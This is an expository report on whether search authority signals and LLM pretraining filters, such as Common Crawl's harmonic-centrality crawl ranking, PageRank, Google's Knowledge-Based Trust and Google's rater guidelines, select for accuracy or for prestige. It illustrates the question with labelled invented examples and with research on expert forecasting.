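# Search Authority Signals and Pretraining Quality Filters: Do They Select for Accuracy or for Prestige?

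## How standing enters what a language model reads

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Most of that writing comes from the web, which includes encyclopedias, hospital advice pages, hobbyist blogs and advertisements. Nobody can check the claims on billions of pages one at a time, so developers and search companies sort pages by features that a computer can measure easily. Several of these features reflect the publisher's standing. There is some evidence that standing is a fair guide to accuracy, and some that it mostly rewards publishers who are already well regarded.

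### Three points of entry

Standing can first enter during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in November 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. Developers select pages from it for the pretraining corpus using quality filters, which are rules or classifiers (small programs that sort items into classes).

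Albalak and colleagues split every method of selecting training data into two parts. A utility function gives each page a number, such as the estimated probability that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism turns that number into a decision about whether to include the page. It may keep only pages that score above 0.9, or it may draw pages at random with a probability equal to their score, so that some low-scoring pages get through. Developers who combine several collections often set one value for all web text and another for all books, then repeat the text they value more, so a page can appear in the training data more than once. OpenAI used a filter of this general kind for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Albalak and colleagues call "high-quality" data an ambiguous target, unlike a well-defined one such as text in a given language. A filter that scores resemblance to Wikipedia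 responds to wording and format and never looks up facts.

Standing can also affect what a model reads after training, when someone asks a question. Many AI systems send the question to a search engine, read a few of the results and write an answer from them. Search engines rank pages partly by authority signals, which are measures of a site's or author's standing, such as links from other sites. The model is unlikely to read a page that ranks far down the results.

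A source's standing can also matter when sources disagree. Two retrieved pages may give different dates for a treaty, or a page may contradict what the model learned in pretraining. The model's answer will usually follow one version, and the name attached to each may affect which one.

These weightings can reinforce or offset one another. A blog post that a quality filter dropped may still turn up in a search years later, and a reader can open it and judge it, but users of a finished model can't see which pages its pretraining filter left out.

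### Three questions about any measure of standing

In this report, *prestige* is a source's standing with others, whether or not its claims are correct. *Accuracy* is the share of a source's checkable claims that are true. A *track record* is a source's past accuracy, established by checking its claims or forecasts against what turned out to be true. A *proxy* is something easy to measure that people use in place of what they want to know. For example, a university's name at the top of a page is a proxy for how carefully the page was written.

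For any proxy that a filter or search engine uses, there are three things to find out:

1. Does the measure respond to standing?
2. Does standing predict accuracy?
3. Does the measure predict accuracy better than the alternatives?

A yes to the first two questions does not guarantee that the measure predicts accuracy, because two positive correlations do not imply a third. Suppose a filter's score correlates at 0.5 with standing, and standing correlates at 0.5 with accuracy. The correlation between the score and accuracy can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The score might reflect the part of standing that comes from money and polish, and miss the part that comes from careful checking. Even a score that does predict accuracy still needs to be compared with either a random draw of pages or a check on a sample of each site's claims.

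### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer filters 1,000 pages. Institutions such as universities, newspapers and public agencies published 100 of them, and 90 of those are accurate. Other people published the other 900, and 450 of those are accurate. The filter keeps 90% of the institutional pages and 10% of the others, and accuracy doesn't affect which pages it keeps within each group.

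| | Pages | Accurate | Kept | Accurate and kept | Accurate and lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| Other | 900 | 450 | 90 | 45 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 180 | 126 | 414 |

Accuracy rises from 54% in the full set to 70% among the kept pages. The entire gain comes from the larger share of institutional pages, which make up a tenth of the full set and half of the kept pages. Accuracy within each group stays the same.

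The filter also loses 414 of the 540 accurate pages. Most of that loss comes from the size of the cut, because a developer with room for only 180 pages would lose at least 360 accurate ones even with a perfect filter. Weighting by standing determines which accurate pages are lost. An accurate institutional page has a 90% chance of being kept, compared with 10% for an equally accurate page by anyone else, so 405 of the 414 lost pages are non-institutional. Their loss matters little if they repeat what the institutional pages contain, but if some are the only accounts of a village flood or of daily life with a rare disease, the training data will lack those facts.

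A rival filter might ignore the publisher and detect errors imperfectly, keeping 30% of accurate pages and 10% of inaccurate ones. It would keep 208 pages, of which 162, or 78%, would be accurate. In this example, the filter based on standing does better than no filter but worse than the rival. The example doesn't show whether anyone could build such a rival at a reasonable cost.

### Range restriction

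The invented filter separates a group of pages that is 90% accurate from one that is 50% accurate, but it does not help find the ten wrong pages among the 100 institutional ones. Statisticians call the general problem range restriction, meaning that a correlation weakens when the comparison covers only a narrow range of cases.

A standard formula from psychological testing gives the size of the effect. If standing correlates with accuracy at 0.6 across the whole web, and varies 30% as much among respected sources, the correlation among those sources is about 0.22. The formula assumes that the relation between standing and accuracy is the same straight line throughout, with the same scatter around it.

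Standing may therefore work well for separating edited text from spam but help little in determining which of two respected newspapers has a casualty figure right. Even if standing correlates only weakly with accuracy among leading newspapers or journals, it can still be useful for cleaning up a web crawl. But a strong correlation across the crawl is a poor reason to trust the more famous of two good newspapers.

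### Why standing might track accuracy, and why it might not

There are good general reasons to expect some connection between a source's standing and its accuracy. Established publishers choose among many writers and can turn away those who keep getting things wrong. Editors read copy before publication, and some publishers also employ fact-checkers. A known source that makes an error can lose subscribers, be mocked by rivals or have to pay libel damages, whereas the owner of an anonymous site can close it and open another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock sets out the same argument about pundits in *How accurate are your pet pundits* (2010). On this view, commentators who reach the opinion pages or television must have good track records, since editors and producers would otherwise have weeded them out.

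These pressures work only where somebody notices the errors and the errors harm the source. Standing also has causes unrelated to accuracy. Wealth buys staff, design and promotion, and connections bring invitations and mentions from colleagues. An early start helps too. A site that people already know appears high in search results, so more readers find it and some link to it, which helps keep it there, while a newcomer with better information may go unseen. The sceptics in Tetlock's column argue that mass media pick voices that cater to popular prejudice, so fame could even go with *lower* accuracy over the long run.

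### Goldman's criteria

A quality filter is in roughly the position of a layperson who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject itself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out what such a person can reasonably go on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates the objective expert, who holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and can use it to answer new questions, from the reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be one. He lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between rivals:

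- the arguments that each expert offers, including how well each answers the other
- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- track records

Goldman is wary of judging a claim by how many experts believe it, and he uses probability theory to show why. When a layperson learns that expert X believes a claim, how much this should raise their confidence depends on the chance that X would believe it if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the layperson multiplies this ratio by another, the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim were true divided by the chance that Y would agree if it were false. If Y simply follows X, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

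Suppose X believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 4. Someone who began at even odds on a claim should be 80% confident in it after learning that X believes it. If Y has the same record and independently believes the claim too, the combined ratio rises to 16 and confidence to 94%. If Y only copies X, confidence should stay at 80%, even with a thousand such copiers. Any measure that counts endorsements, whether links or citations, can be inflated by copying in the same way.

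A sponsor's interests can matter even among studies that look equally scholarly. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A filter that scores for academic prose would probably have rated both groups alike.

Credentials and track records are separate items on the list because they provide different kinds of evidence. In Goldman's account, a credential is a form of agreement. The people who award a degree attest that the student has mastered the methods and beliefs they consider basic, so if the whole field is mistaken, its graduates have learned the same mistake. A track record provides evidence that doesn't depend on experts agreeing with each other, and Goldman thinks it may be the best evidence a layperson has. Checking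 an expert's answers seems to require expertise, but laypeople can check some predictions once the predicted date arrives. Almost nobody alive in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can therefore recognize expertise in a forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things.

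Goldman argues that if experts with proven records train others, the trainees plausibly have similar abilities, and that the proven experts can also vouch for colleagues. A credential can therefore be evidence of ability when it traces back to results that somebody once checked, though this evidence weakens as the chain back to those results gets longer or looser. Goldman concedes that laypeople can only occasionally obtain track records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right.

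### Tetlock's forecasters

Political forecasting offers a rare chance to compare experts' standing with their track record, because events eventually show whether each forecast was right. *Forecasting Tournaments*, a review by Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), reports that Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for his 2005 book. The project ran for almost 20 years. Jason Collins explains in an online chapter named after the book, *Expert Political judgment*, that each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was.

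The experts did poorly. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a detailed reader's summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces the scores on a scale where higher is better. Experts as a group scored 0.00, random guessing scored −0.01 and the best statistical models scored 0.07. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference. Fame had the strongest effect of these background factors, a "mild negative correlation" in which better-known experts did somewhat worse.

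CNN Money's popular account, *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006), called fame the "one consistent differentiator" among the experts, but *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists it among factors that did not reach statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that fame did not help the experts' accuracy than that it hurt it.

There is a plausible reason why prominent experts would forecast less accurately. Tetlock found that style of thought separated his experts better than background did. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and hedge, scored 0.015, while "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, scored −0.025, which is worse than random guessing. In a passage of his book quoted in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, Tetlock reports that experts who framed arguments in "on the one hand" terms were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent in the media (0.28). The second tendency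 is weak, since a correlation of 0.28 means that the two traits share about 8% of their variation. Tetlock adds that cause probably runs both ways, because journalists seek out overconfident experts and overconfident experts seek out journalists.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows about expertise in general. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi concludes from the evidence on judgement under uncertainty that experts are not significantly more likely than novices to be right. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock left out the questions specialists find too easy, where they would most clearly beat the public. This is another case of range restriction, here in the questions. The range of experts was also narrow. According to Collins, they beat undergraduates, but experience did not predict which experts did better. Caplan's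 objection seems right, but it does not undermine the result about fame, because famous and obscure experts faced the same kind of question.

Two features of the design limit how far the study's results apply to web pages. Tetlock promised the experts anonymity and gave them no prize for doing well, so he measured their typical effort rather than their best. He also studied forecasts, where editors can catch far fewer errors than in reported facts, because an editor can check the date of last year's election but not the winner of the next one.

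In later tournaments that rewarded accuracy, forecasters' track records predicted how well they would do. Between 2011 and 2013 the research arm of the US intelligence agencies had five teams forecast the same events. It scored them by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a forecaster who gave 0.8 to something that then happened incurred a penalty of 0.04, and one who gave it 0.2 incurred 0.64. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found individual skill "surprisingly consistent over time". Tetlock's team grouped its top 2% into elite teams each year. If luck had put these people at the top, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year, but Tetlock and colleagues report that they did not. By contrast, Dan Gardner and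 Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), judged the predictive value of doctorates, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes to be "not zero but it is disconcertingly close to zero".

Proxies remain in use because track records take time to build. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied the "cold start problem", in which nobody has a record yet. Measures taken before any forecasting began, especially intelligence, were useful predictors of accuracy at first, but past performance became a better predictor as results came in. A developer sorting a web crawl has the same problem with nearly every site, since nobody has scored the claims of most of them. Fame is no substitute for a record either. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to see the future and know it when you see it* that a celebrated pundit has little reason to enter a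 tournament against ordinary people, because everyone expects the pundit to win and the best available result is a tie.

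## Links against facts: PageRank and Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described Google, then a research prototype at Stanford, which ranked pages partly by who linked to them. In 2015 a team at Google scored sites by whether their facts were correct and compared those scores with PageRank scores. The two were almost uncorrelated, although the comparison has several weaknesses.

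### Links as votes

Early search engines mainly matched the words of a query to the words on a page. Brin and Page complained that this buried good results under junk. One major engine returned a page with a picture and a one-line insult for the query "Bill Clinton". In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own search page in the top ten results for its name. Some advertisers also filled pages with text meant to mislead the engines. Links are harder to fake than text because a site's owner has much less control over who links to the site than over what it says.

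Scholars had long counted citations to judge the importance of a paper, and others had already applied the idea to the web by counting the links to each page. Brin and Page changed the count in two ways. A link from a page with a high score is worth more than a link from a page with a low one, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them. They called the result PageRank:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

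T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, and C(T) is the number of outgoing links on page T. The damping factor d is usually 0.85, so every page gets a base score of 0.15 and the rest of its score comes from the pages that link to it.

Brin and Page explained the formula with a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank reflects how often the surfer lands on it. Their text has two slips. They call d the chance that the surfer gets bored, but in the formula it is the chance that the surfer follows another link. They also say that the scores add to 1, but the formula as printed makes them average 1.

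The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published a related method in the same year, in "Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment". He gave each page two scores, one as a "hub" and one as an "authority". Good hubs link to many good authorities, and good authorities receive links from many good hubs. Because both scores are calculated from links, a page can be rated an authority even if none of its statements are true.

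### A four-page example

Suppose the whole web consists of four pages. A town newspaper links to a gossip site. The gossip site links to the newspaper and to a fan blog. The fan blog and a local historian's page both link to the newspaper, but no page links to the historian's. Every page starts with a score of 1, and each round applies the formula to the scores from the round before.

In the first round, the newspaper receives half of the gossip site's score and all of the blog's and the historian's, for a total of 2.5. Multiplying by 0.85 and adding 0.15 gives 2.28.

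| Page | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.00 | 2.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| Gossip site | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fan blog | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Historian | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores swing at first because the newspaper and the gossip site pass votes back and forth, but after ten rounds they are within about 0.01 of their final values. A random surfer would spend 39% of the time at the newspaper, 37% at the gossip site, 20% at the fan blog and 4% at the historian's page.

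The gossip site and the fan blog have one incoming link each, but the gossip site scores almost twice as much. Its link comes from the top-scoring page, which links to nothing else, while the blog gets only half of the gossip site's vote. The historian's score of 0.15 and the newspaper's score of 1.58 would stay the same even if everything on the historian's page were true and every story in the newspaper were false.

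### What a link is evidence of

Links arguably carry some information about quality. Brin and Page pointed out that a page with a single link from the home page of Yahoo, then a hand-compiled directory, is probably worth a look, since Yahoo would be unlikely to link to a poor page. This resembles Goldman's case for trusting credentials.

The argument depends on why people link. An editor who reads a page before linking to it has checked it to some degree. Other people link to a page because it is funny, a friend runs it, or everyone else has linked to it. Goldman would discount the last kind of link as a copied endorsement, but it raises a page's PageRank like any other.

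Brin and Page described PageRank as a measure of "citation importance" that matches people's subjective idea of importance, although elsewhere they called it a "quality ranking". They did not claim that it measured truth, so it would be unfair to fault it for failing to do so. Problems arise when somebody uses a measure of importance to decide what is reliable, or what to train a language model on.

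### How links shape Common Crawl

A page's link standing affects pretraining before any quality filter runs, because Common Crawl can't fetch every page it knows about. An average monthly crawl captures three billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by the archive's main crawl engineer (Nagel, 2023).

The method of choosing among them has changed over the years. Common Crawl's first crawler, which ran until 2012, calculated PageRank. The archive then relied for several years on lists of addresses donated by a search engine called blekko. Since 2017 it has used a different link-based measure, *harmonic centrality*. For a domain x (a registered web address such as stanford.edu), the formula is:

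H(x) = 1/d(y₁, x) + 1/d(y₂, x) + …

The sum runs over all other domains, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. Domains with no route to x add nothing. In the four-page example, treating each page as a domain, all three other pages link to the newspaper, which scores 3. The gossip site scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, the fan blog scores 1 + ½ + ⅓ = 1.83, and the historian scores 0.

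The two measures put the four pages in the same order, but they work differently. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality does not split a page's vote among its outgoing links. A direct link adds 1 whether it comes from an obscure blog or a famous newspaper, but the newspaper's link also brings the many sites that link to the newspaper within two steps. Long chains of links also count for more than in PageRank. According to an explanation quoted by the trade publication Search Engine Journal, PageRank shrinks a contribution by a constant factor at each step, so the contribution eventually falls much faster than harmonic centrality's 1/distance.

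Common Crawl adopted harmonic centrality partly because of spam. When it released its first in-house map of links in May 2017, covering 385 million hosts, it said the measure produced a ranking less influenced by spam. Nagel reports that in October 2017 the crawler encountered a cluster of 70,000 spam domains that link to one another, and 56 million of their pages entered the crawl, 1.5% of the total. One sign he uses to detect such clusters is a domain with a low rank and a great many outgoing links.

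Each domain's rank limits how many of its pages the crawler may take. In 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for each top domain and 1,000 for each domain ranked below 64 million or never seen before, with a logarithmic scale in between. Allison (2024) asked on the archive's mailing list, in *URL seeds?*, how the crawl chooses its starting addresses. Nagel replied that the approach was still the same apart from minor changes in weights and thresholds. He called it a stratified sample, in which a domain's harmonic centrality rank determines the size of its share.

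The practice seems to have continued into 2026. In a January post on Common Crawl's blog, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026) wrote that the crawler uses both harmonic centrality and PageRank, and that it visits sites with high harmonic centrality more often. Burns reports that search engine optimisers (SEOs), consultants who help sites rank higher in search results, now check their clients' web graph ranks in the hope of getting more of those clients' pages into training data. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) announced a tool that lets anyone look up a domain's two scores over time.

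The 35,000-to-1 gap affects fewer small sites than its size suggests. Three billion pages from 35 million domains average about 86 pages per domain, so the 1,000-page limit rarely matters to a hobbyist with 50 pages, though the crawler may still miss some of them. The limit matters more for a large archive on an obscure domain, such as a patients' forum with a decade of posts.

Ranking by domain also attaches standing to the address rather than the author. In data from 2021, Nagel's slides put the blog hosts wordpress.com and blogspot.com at ranks 18 and 24. Stanford, the highest-ranked American university in the slides, was 78th in a separate list, and Harvard was 98th. An amateur who writes on wordpress.com therefore shares a higher rank than any American university in the slides, but would start at the bottom with a new domain. This advantage is limited because the crawler takes at most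 500,000 subdomains from any one domain, and wordpress.com had 5.9 million known ones.

In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Baack (2024) draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main engineer and concludes that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. Baack argues that sites connected to digitally marginalised communities are less likely to be included because the crawler favours domains with many incoming links. In a peer-reviewed version of the study, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) adds that model developers show little sign of having thought about these limits.

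A high rank doesn't guarantee a place in the archive either. Facebook is among the highest-ranked domains in Common Crawl's data, but Baack reports that Facebook and the *New York Times* both block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Owners of prominent sites can therefore partly undo the ranking's preference for them, for reasons that may have more to do with copyright than accuracy.

It is not clear whether the pages the crawler favours are more accurate than those it skips. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* observed that Nagel's design involves choices about which domains are important, and wished for independent measurements of those choices. Measuring the choices' effect on accuracy would require a way to score millions of sites by the truth of what they publish.

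### Scoring sites by their facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google built an automated score for a website's accuracy, based on the facts it states. They define accuracy as the probability that the value a site gives for a fact is correct. A site with few facts is not penalized for having few, as long as they are correct.

The system first has to turn web pages into claims it can compare. Sixteen extraction programs scan each page for *triples*, which consist of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A program might take the phrase "A, the president of B" to mean that A is a citizen of B, which is wrong when B is a company. Dong and colleagues say that such extraction errors are far more common than errors on the pages themselves, so a naive system would mark sites down for mistakes made by its own software.

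"Knowledge-Based Trust: Estimating the Trustworthiness of Web Sources" illustrates the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages correctly give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The extractors misread several pages and produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", so a simple count would result in a tie.

The method breaks the tie by weighting each extractor by its reliability. Let R be the chance that an extractor reports a claim that is on the page, and Q the chance that it reports a claim that is not there. If the extractor reports the claim, the method adds ln(R/Q) to the total. If it doesn't, the method adds ln[(1 − R)/(1 − Q)], which is negative for any extractor that does better than chance. The best extractor in the example has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so it adds or subtracts 4.6. The worst has R = Q = 0.17, so it doesn't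 change the total.

For example, a poor extractor misreads one of the two pages that give Kenya as giving "USA", which adds 0.4 to the total. Three better extractors find no such claim there, which subtracts 4.6, 0.7 and 4.5. The total of −9.4 corresponds to a probability below 0.01% that the page gives "USA", so the system treats the reading as a software error.

After estimating what each page claims, the system estimates which claim is true. A page's vote has weight ln[nA/(1 − A)], where A is the page's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. With A = 0.6 for every page and n = 10, each vote is worth 2.7. "USA" gets 10.8 from its four pages and "Kenya" gets 5.4 from its two, giving probabilities of 99.5% and 0.4%.

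The system then sets each page's accuracy to the average probability of the claims on it, so pages that gave "USA" count for more in the next round and pages that gave "Kenya" count for less. It also updates the reliability of the extractors, then repeats the cycle. This resembles PageRank, except that a page scores well when its claims match those on other accurate pages, rather than when other good pages link to it. The score is therefore closer to a measure of truth, though it still measures a kind of agreement.

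### Freebase as the answer key

Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database of facts, to anchor the scores outside this circle. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only a different object for the same subject and predicate. If Freebase had no object for that subject and predicate, they left the triple out of the test. They also counted impossible triples as false, such as one that gives an athlete's weight as more than 1,000 pounds.

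These rules let them label 1.3 billion of their 2.8 billion triples, and 11.5% of the labelled triples were true. The figure is low mostly because of bad extraction, so it doesn't mean that 88.5% of what people write on the web is false. The rule for false triples can also penalise a correct page. If Freebase lists only one of an actor's two children, a page that names the other will look wrong.

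Using Freebase to set each source's starting accuracy nearly halved the system's error. Dong and colleagues measured error as the average squared difference between the system's probabilities and the Freebase labels. It was 0.105 when every source started with the same default accuracy and 0.054 when the starting values were based on Freebase. Since Freebase also supplied the test labels, some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with Freebase rather than with the facts.

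### The comparison with PageRank

Dong and colleagues started with more than two billion pages from 26 million websites. They could score the 119 million pages (about 6%) and 5.6 million websites (about a fifth) that had at least five triples the system rated as correctly extracted. Slightly more than half of the scored sites had an accuracy above 0.8.

The Google researchers then plotted accuracy against PageRank for 2,000 randomly chosen websites and found the two "almost orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Next, they looked at sites where the two scores disagreed sharply.

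Google's researchers checked 100 random sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 by examining ten triples from each by hand. A site passed if at least nine of its triples were true, at least nine were correctly extracted, at least nine were relevant to the site's main topic, and the facts were not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. Twelve sites failed because they had too many trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site whose triples mostly gave the films' language as Hindi. The other three failed on relevance or extraction, and no site failed because its facts were false.

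The other check covered 15 celebrity gossip sites. Fourteen were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Forums also tended to score badly on accuracy. For example, a user on Yahoo's question site wrote that Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand, which Dong and colleagues corrected to Wales, citing Wikipedia.

### How much the comparison can bear

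The hand check is good evidence that the method can find accurate sites that few people link to, which are the sites link-based ranking serves worst. Of the 85 reliable sites, 65 had a PageRank of 0.5 or less. It is harder to tell whether reliable sites have fewer links than other sites, because Dong and colleagues don't report how many of all websites have a PageRank above 0.5. If half of all websites do, then reliable sites, at 20 out of 85, have fewer links than average, but if only a tenth do, they have more.

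The gossip sites are weaker evidence than they seem. They came from a published list of the 15 most popular sites of their kind, so we would expect them to have many links. A gossip site could also get three facts in four right and still rank in the bottom half for accuracy, because the median site scores a little over 0.8.

The near-zero correlation across the 2,000 sites may understate the true one for two reasons. First, a site needed only five triples to get a score. If a site is right 80% of the time, a score based on five facts will typically be off by about 18 percentage points by chance, which weakens the measured correlation. Second, the scored sites exclude the four-fifths from which the system could not extract enough facts. If that group includes many spam sites and link farms, the comparison leaves out the sites that PageRank is best at pushing down, a problem known as range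 restriction. The study therefore supports the view that links are a weak signal of accuracy among sites that publish checkable facts, but it doesn't show that links are useless for cleaning up a crawl.

Freebase drew much of its content from Wikipedia, so the accuracy score favors sites that agree with Wikipedia, whether or not Wikipedia is right. The score also covers only facts that fit into a triple, like birthplaces and nationalities. A clinic's website could give the correct address and founding date and still recommend a treatment that doesn't work. Accuracy on simple facts may indicate how careful a publisher is, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether sites that get birthplaces right also get harder things right.

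Copying is a more serious problem, because the voting formula assumes sources are independent. Suppose three more sites copy the false claim about Obama, so that five pages now give "Kenya" and four give "USA". If every page still has an accuracy of 0.6, the formula assigns "Kenya" a probability of about 94%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe detecting copying among billions of sources as an open problem.

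A track record can at least partly protect against this. Suppose checks against Freebase had already shown that the five "Kenya" pages were right on only 30% of other facts, and the four "USA" pages on 80%. Each "Kenya" vote would then count for about 1.5 and each "USA" vote for about 3.7, so "USA" would win by 14.8 to 7.3 despite having fewer pages. The protection disappears if usually accurate sites all copied one false claim from the same trusted source.

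Dong and colleagues proposed their score as a signal to use alongside PageRank and did not report using it in Google's live search results. They listed what still needed work, including detecting copied information, removing trivial and irrelevant facts, and extracting more kinds of claims. Current language models could probably help most with extraction, since they can identify claims that don't fit a fixed list of predicates. Checking more claims would also require a larger reference database, since Freebase had no entry for most of the triples the system had already extracted.

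## Google's rater guidelines and site quality score

Google pays contract workers, called search quality raters, to judge claims that software cannot reduce to a subject, a predicate and an object, such as the claim that a clinic's advice on chest pain is sound. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) puts their number at about 16,000. They work from Google's 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025), dated 11 September 2025. Google called this edition a minor update, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. It still seems to be current, since *Google quality rater*, a post on the Italian search consultant's blog maxvalle.it, described it as the latest revision in August 2026.

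Under the manual, raters treat both reputation and accuracy as evidence of quality. Google's software also calculates its own quality score, and exhibits from a US antitrust case partly show how the score works.

### What a rater does

A rater receives a web address, explores the page and its site, and moves a slider to one of nine positions from Lowest to Highest. The rater first considers the page's purpose. Google does not prefer one honest purpose to another, so an encyclopedia entry has no built-in advantage over a joke page.

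The rater then checks for harm and immediately gives the Lowest rating to pages that incite violence, run scams, mislead people in dangerous ways or deceive visitors about their purpose. Because this check comes first, a dangerous page should fail however well written it is and whoever published it.

If the page passes, the rater examines its main content, the part that directly serves the page's purpose, such as the text of an article or a working calculator. Google asks raters to consider how much effort, originality and skill went into it and, on informational pages, whether it is accurate. Raters should spend a few minutes on this and test the page's features, for example by adding a product to a shop's basket.

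Next, for every page quality task, Google requires the rater to research the reputation of the site and, if someone else wrote the content, of the author. The rater searches for what outsiders say about the site, using queries such as "ibm -site:ibm.com", which leaves out IBM's own pages. Traffic figures do not count as evidence of reputation. If a site's description of itself conflicts with that of reputable independent sources, the rater should believe the independent sources.

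The rater also assesses E-E-A-T, which stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means first-hand acquaintance with the topic, and expertise means the necessary knowledge or skill. Authoritativeness is the extent to which people know the site or author as a go-to source, which is close to what this report calls prestige. Trust is the extent to which a page is "accurate, honest, safe, and reliable". Google calls trust the most important of the four, so a financial scam has low E-E-A-T even if its author is a highly experienced scammer.

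How strict the rater should be depends on the topic. Google uses the name YMYL, short for "Your Money or Your Life", for topics that could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. It treats YMYL as a spectrum and gives examples along it:

| Clearly YMYL | Possibly YMYL | Unlikely to be YMYL |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami evacuation routes | Weather forecast | Music award winners |
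| When to go to the emergency room | How often to replace a toothbrush | How often to wash jeans |
| Buying prescription drugs | Review of a type of car | Buying pencils |

In doubtful cases, a rater asks whether a careful person would consult experts to avoid harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend.

### Where standing is the evidence

Much of the reputation research that raters do concerns prestige. For news sites, Google counts prestigious awards and a history of high-quality original reporting as strong evidence of a good reputation. For YMYL topics, it counts recommendations from professional societies as strong evidence. For academics, journalists and other professionals who publish their work, raters can look at degrees, citations and expert co-authors.

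Google suggests searching the English Wikipedia as one way for raters to learn about a company, and several of its worked examples rely on the results. In one, the rater reads on Wikipedia that the *Christian Science Monitor* has won several prestigious awards and infers that its website has a good reputation.

Goldman's point about copied endorsements applies to raters. A rater who finds praise on Wikipedia and then confirms it in the news articles that Wikipedia cites may have found one judgement twice. Google's rankings also affect what raters find, because raters use Google to research a site's reputation. If highly ranked pages repeat a flattering view of a site, raters are more likely to find it, and their ratings help Google evaluate its rankings.

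Reputation research is more convincing when it uncovers misconduct. One of Google's examples is a shop that sells children's jungle gyms. Its website looks perfectly good, so someone who looked only there would probably miss the problem. But reviewers on several sites report sending money and receiving nothing, and a news article describes financial fraud. The reviews are closer to a track record than to prestige, because they describe what happened to the people who wrote them.

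Google also limits the harm to small publishers by telling raters that a lack of reputation is neither a good nor a bad sign for a small website, because many local businesses and community groups rely on word of mouth. Still, a famous site's good reputation can raise its rating, which gives it an advantage over an unknown site.

### The Cleveland Clinic example

Another of Google's examples is clevelandclinic.org, the website of a large American hospital. The rater finds a statement on Wikipedia that the Cleveland Clinic is regarded as one of the top four hospitals in the United States, and can confirm it in news articles that Wikipedia cites. Google concludes from this that users can trust the site's medical information.

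The ranking supports that conclusion only if several assumptions hold, and it measures none of them. The hospital must deserve its reputation for treating patients. Its skill in treatment must carry over to its website, whose writers may never see a patient. It must also keep the pages up to date and describe the treatments it sells as frankly as those it doesn't. These assumptions are plausible, since a leading hospital has specialists who can review its pages and a reputation to protect.

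The example also falls short of Google's rule, elsewhere in the manual, that raters should research a site's reputation for the kind of content on the page. For a medical page, that means its reputation for providing medical information, which a hospital ranking doesn't measure.

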